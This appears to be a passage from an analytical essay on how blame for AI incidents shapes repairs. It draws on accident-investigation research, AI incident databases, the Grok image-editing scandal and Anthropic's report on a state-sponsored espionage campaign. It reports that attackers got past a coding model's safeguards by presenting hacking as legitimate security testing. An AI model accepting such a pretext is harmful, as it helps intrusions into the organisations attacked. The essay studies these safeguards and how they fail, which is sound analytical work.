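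They conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. In the chatbot fraud, it would mean the messaging service's spam filter and the victims' banks. But their argument fits the fraud less well than phishing, because a refund notice that asks for a fee is suspicious in itself. A model could learn to refuse to write one with little effect on honest shops.

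The best-known reply is Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), which argues that some interventions make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of this. They support training models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they do not call other training against misuse useless.

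The essay originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but it was corrected after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. The correction adds that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails is not. So a model that lacks context can still be a good place for a safeguard if refusing would block few legitimate requests.

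The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a refusal would hurt honest users, and refusing requests for emails would hurt them much more than refusing requests for nudes.

The essay also dates from before AI agents were in wide use, and its argument is weaker when the model carries out the misuse itself. A model that scans a company's network, breaks in and copies the data has much more information about what its user is doing than a model that writes one email, although the user can still lie about having permission.

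Developers also remain responsible when the defence moves outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build safety into a model, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also suggest that people still believe models can be made safe because such safety would give companies a clear test for release and make them liable only when a model's guarantees failed.

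Safety engineers divide their work in a similar way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast "upstream" work on what a model can do in any setting with "downstream" work on a system in its actual setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. CSET warns that relying only on model-based approaches could neglect failures of human oversight and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting. A safer model would still have left no one at the shop responsible for the developer's warning.

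### What investigators find and what they fix

Better evidence on whether repairs follow the named cause comes from outside AI. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight accident investigation manuals, all of which assumed that causes lead to an accident in a complex but linear way. The researchers concluded that investigators find the kinds of cause their accident model covers, and that those causes typically become the problems to fix. Because they studied manuals, they provide better evidence of what investigators are told to look for than of what organisations went on to repair.

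For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), the same team then interviewed 22 accident investigators from several fields in Sweden. The team found that many factors affected whether findings led to recommendations. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", for which a practical remedy was already available. The available remedies therefore also influence which cause an investigator names. For example, an investigator might name the filter as the cause partly because the filter firm can update it within days.

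Investigators may also put less care into recommendations than into finding causes. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a study of 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, found that they spent comparatively little time suggesting remedies and had little support for doing so.

Three bodies investigated the same hospital death in Sweden. In October 2010, a patient recovering from a heart-valve operation died at night, hours after doctors had moved her to another intensive care unit because theirs was running out of beds. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) compared the three reports in *One event, three investigations*. The hospital took four months and wrote 14 pages. The health regulator reviewed the hospital's work in 18 pages, and the national accident investigators took 33 months and wrote 81 pages.

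Despite the extra time, the causes identified barely changed. The hospital and the national investigators each listed four causes, all from the last few hours of the patient's life. Both lists included a poor handover between staff, the lack of clear rules for patients housed in another unit, and problems with how staff used the heart monitor.

The hospital and the national investigators identified nearly the same causes but proposed different remedies, because they could instruct different parties. The hospital aimed its remedies at working procedures and staff behaviour. Swedish law lets the national investigators address recommendations only to regulators, so they told the regulator to make sure the hospital had a safety management system and followed it.

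But problems that nobody named as a cause got no remedy. The national investigators found 17 reports about heart monitoring in that unit between 2006 and 2012, and noted that the monitor's manual ran to 366 pages. The manufacturer found no fault in the device, and none of the three reports examined how staff and the monitor interacted or why beds were short across Swedish healthcare. Wrigstad and colleagues caution that the hospital's report was a main source for the later ones, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

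Naming a cause does not guarantee a strong remedy. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed eight years of investigations at a large American academic hospital. According to ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, the hospital conducted 302 analyses from 2001 to 2008, more than a third of them involving a death, and 106 of the analyses proposed 731 solutions. The most common were training (20 percent), changes to a process (19.6 percent) and reinforcing existing policy (15.2 percent). The researchers considered these weaker actions, less likely to prevent a recurrence. Some types of event kept recurring, including surgeons leaving objects inside patients.

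The study shows that investigators can analyse the same kind of event repeatedly without stopping it. A company that responds to each missed scam by reminding staff of its fraud policy could likewise keep missing scams. The recurrences are not proof that the weak remedies were at fault, since there was no comparison with similar hospitals that chose stronger ones. The study also did not test whether blaming a person led to training while blaming equipment led to a new design.

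### Judging a miss by the harm that followed

Which misses get investigated depends partly on luck. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, as well as the outcome. They rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked said outcomes should not count.

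Suppose two shops turn down their chatbots' filters by the same amount for the same reason, and a fraudster finds only one of the chatbots. The two managers' decisions were equally good or bad given what they knew, but only the manager of the shop the fraudster found is likely to lose their job, and only that shop is likely to review its settings. A record that counts harms has the same bias because it leaves out the other shop.

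Outcomes are still evidence when the people judging do not know what the risk was. Two hundred losses suggest that fraudsters were more interested in shops' chatbots than either manager thought, and both shops should act on that. But it would be a mistake to conclude that one manager was careless and the other was not. The same caution applies to judging OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user.

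### What happens after AI incidents

Two large-scale studies have examined responses to AI incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues used 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, with one news article per entry. They used a language model to extract the responses mentioned in each article and sort them into 32 types. The model found at least one response in about 71 percent of the entries.

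Investigations were the most common type. Action by courts, police or regulators appeared in 34 to 45 percent of the classified records in each database, while companies restricting or withdrawing a system appeared in 20 to 25 percent. Denial or avoidance appeared in only 3 to 4 percent, which is probably an undercount because companies that say nothing seldom make the news.

These figures describe what journalists report, and while lawsuits are public, a developer can retrain a model without telling anyone. The study also counts promises as responses, whether or not anyone kept them. Because it used the first article linked to each incident in every database, it will have missed many later repairs. The labels are reasonably consistent. When two people independently labelled 300 records, each person's labels were closer to the model's than to the other person's.

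Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. Its editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. (One passage of the paper gives the number of tagged reports as 64, but 163 matches the paper's percentages.) The tag was meant for official statements by developers or deployers, but only five of the reports were such statements. In those five, the companies said they intended to learn but gave almost no detail about what they had learned or would change.

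Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in 45 percent of all incidents but only 33 percent of those with a response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4 percent of all incidents but 29 percent of those with a response. This works out to a response in roughly 4 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second.

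The contrast is less surprising given that, when no company was known, the "responses" came from victims, schools and legislators. Such responses show public demand for action more than repairs. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023, which may favour recent deepfakes over older incidents. Richards and colleagues warn that the database is not a representative sample, and 48 incidents are too few to support firm conclusions.

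The paper also suggests that the victim's power affects how a company responds. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post. When a later incident harmed another organisation, Microsoft opened an investigation within a month. The comparison covers two cases, and the paper calls its evidence tentative.

Neither study can show whether blame affects repairs. Popchanovska and colleagues classify responses without recording which cause people blamed, and they state that they did not establish causes or test whether responses worked. Richards and colleagues record who built and deployed each system, not who was blamed. A known developer may be blameless, and the public may blame a platform that is listed as neither developer nor deployer.

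### Grok's images and Anthropic's espionage case

Two cases that Gomez and colleagues escalated can be examined more closely because the companies involved said publicly whom they blamed and what they changed.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in sexualised poses or revealing clothes. Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. But in January, Britain's Ofcom and then the European Commission opened investigations into X.

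Musk and X blamed the users who misused Grok, but the company changed Grok's safeguards rather than relying on suspensions alone. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Pressure from regulators is a likely reason, but the public outcry came at the same time and nobody can separate their effects.

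Anthropic described the other case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic also acknowledged that the attackers had got past the model's training by disguising their work as legitimate security testing.

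Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Although its headline was about the attacker, it also changed its safeguards by expanding its detection of such attacks and developing better classifiers for malicious activity. It did not propose removing the model's hacking skills, arguing that defenders need the same abilities.

| | Grok's images | Espionage campaign |
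|---|---|---|
| Whom the company blamed | Users | A state-sponsored group |
| Whom others blamed | Regulators investigated X | – |
| Action against attackers | Threatened consequences for illegal content | Banned accounts and worked with the authorities |
| Change to safeguards | Limited, then blocked, certain image edits | Expanded detection and improved classifiers |

Both companies blamed the attackers, but one blocked a category of request and the other mainly improved its monitoring. What legitimate users lose when a model refuses, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe, explains the difference better than blame does. Few people have a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photograph, but security staff test networks every day. Both cases were heavily scrutinized, though, and companies may do less about misuse that nobody reports.

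### Whether a full list of factors is enough

The headline cause may hardly matter as long as the record lists every contributing factor. The filter firm can use the record to fix the filter, and the developer can use it to fix the model. X and Anthropic both changed their safeguards even though they blamed the attackers. The Swedish hospital case also supports this view, because investigators who agreed on the causes still chose different remedies.

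That works best for companies that read the whole record and control one of the factors in it. Legislators and the public mostly read headlines, and a law about perpetrators will do little to change a platform. Even within a company, the factor listed first is likely to be funded first when the budget is limited. Judging by the manuals that Lundberg and colleagues studied, this seems to start during the investigation, because a factor the investigator never looked for won't be on the list.

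A complete list of factors also doesn't get a factor fixed if nobody is responsible for fixing it. In the chatbot fraud, all three companies could read in the record that nobody had acted on the developer's flag, and each could still assume that one of the others would handle the next flag.

The record could reduce this problem by listing, on a separate line for each factor, who is responsible for the repair, whether they have promised it or done it, and whether the same kind of miss happened again. An empty line would then be easy to spot, whatever the headline.

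Researchers could also test how much the headline matters by giving safety managers the same list of factors under different headlines, one naming the filter and another the fraudster, and asking them to divide a fixed budget among the repairs. If the managers divided it in much the same way under each headline, editors could spend less time on the headline and more on completing the list.
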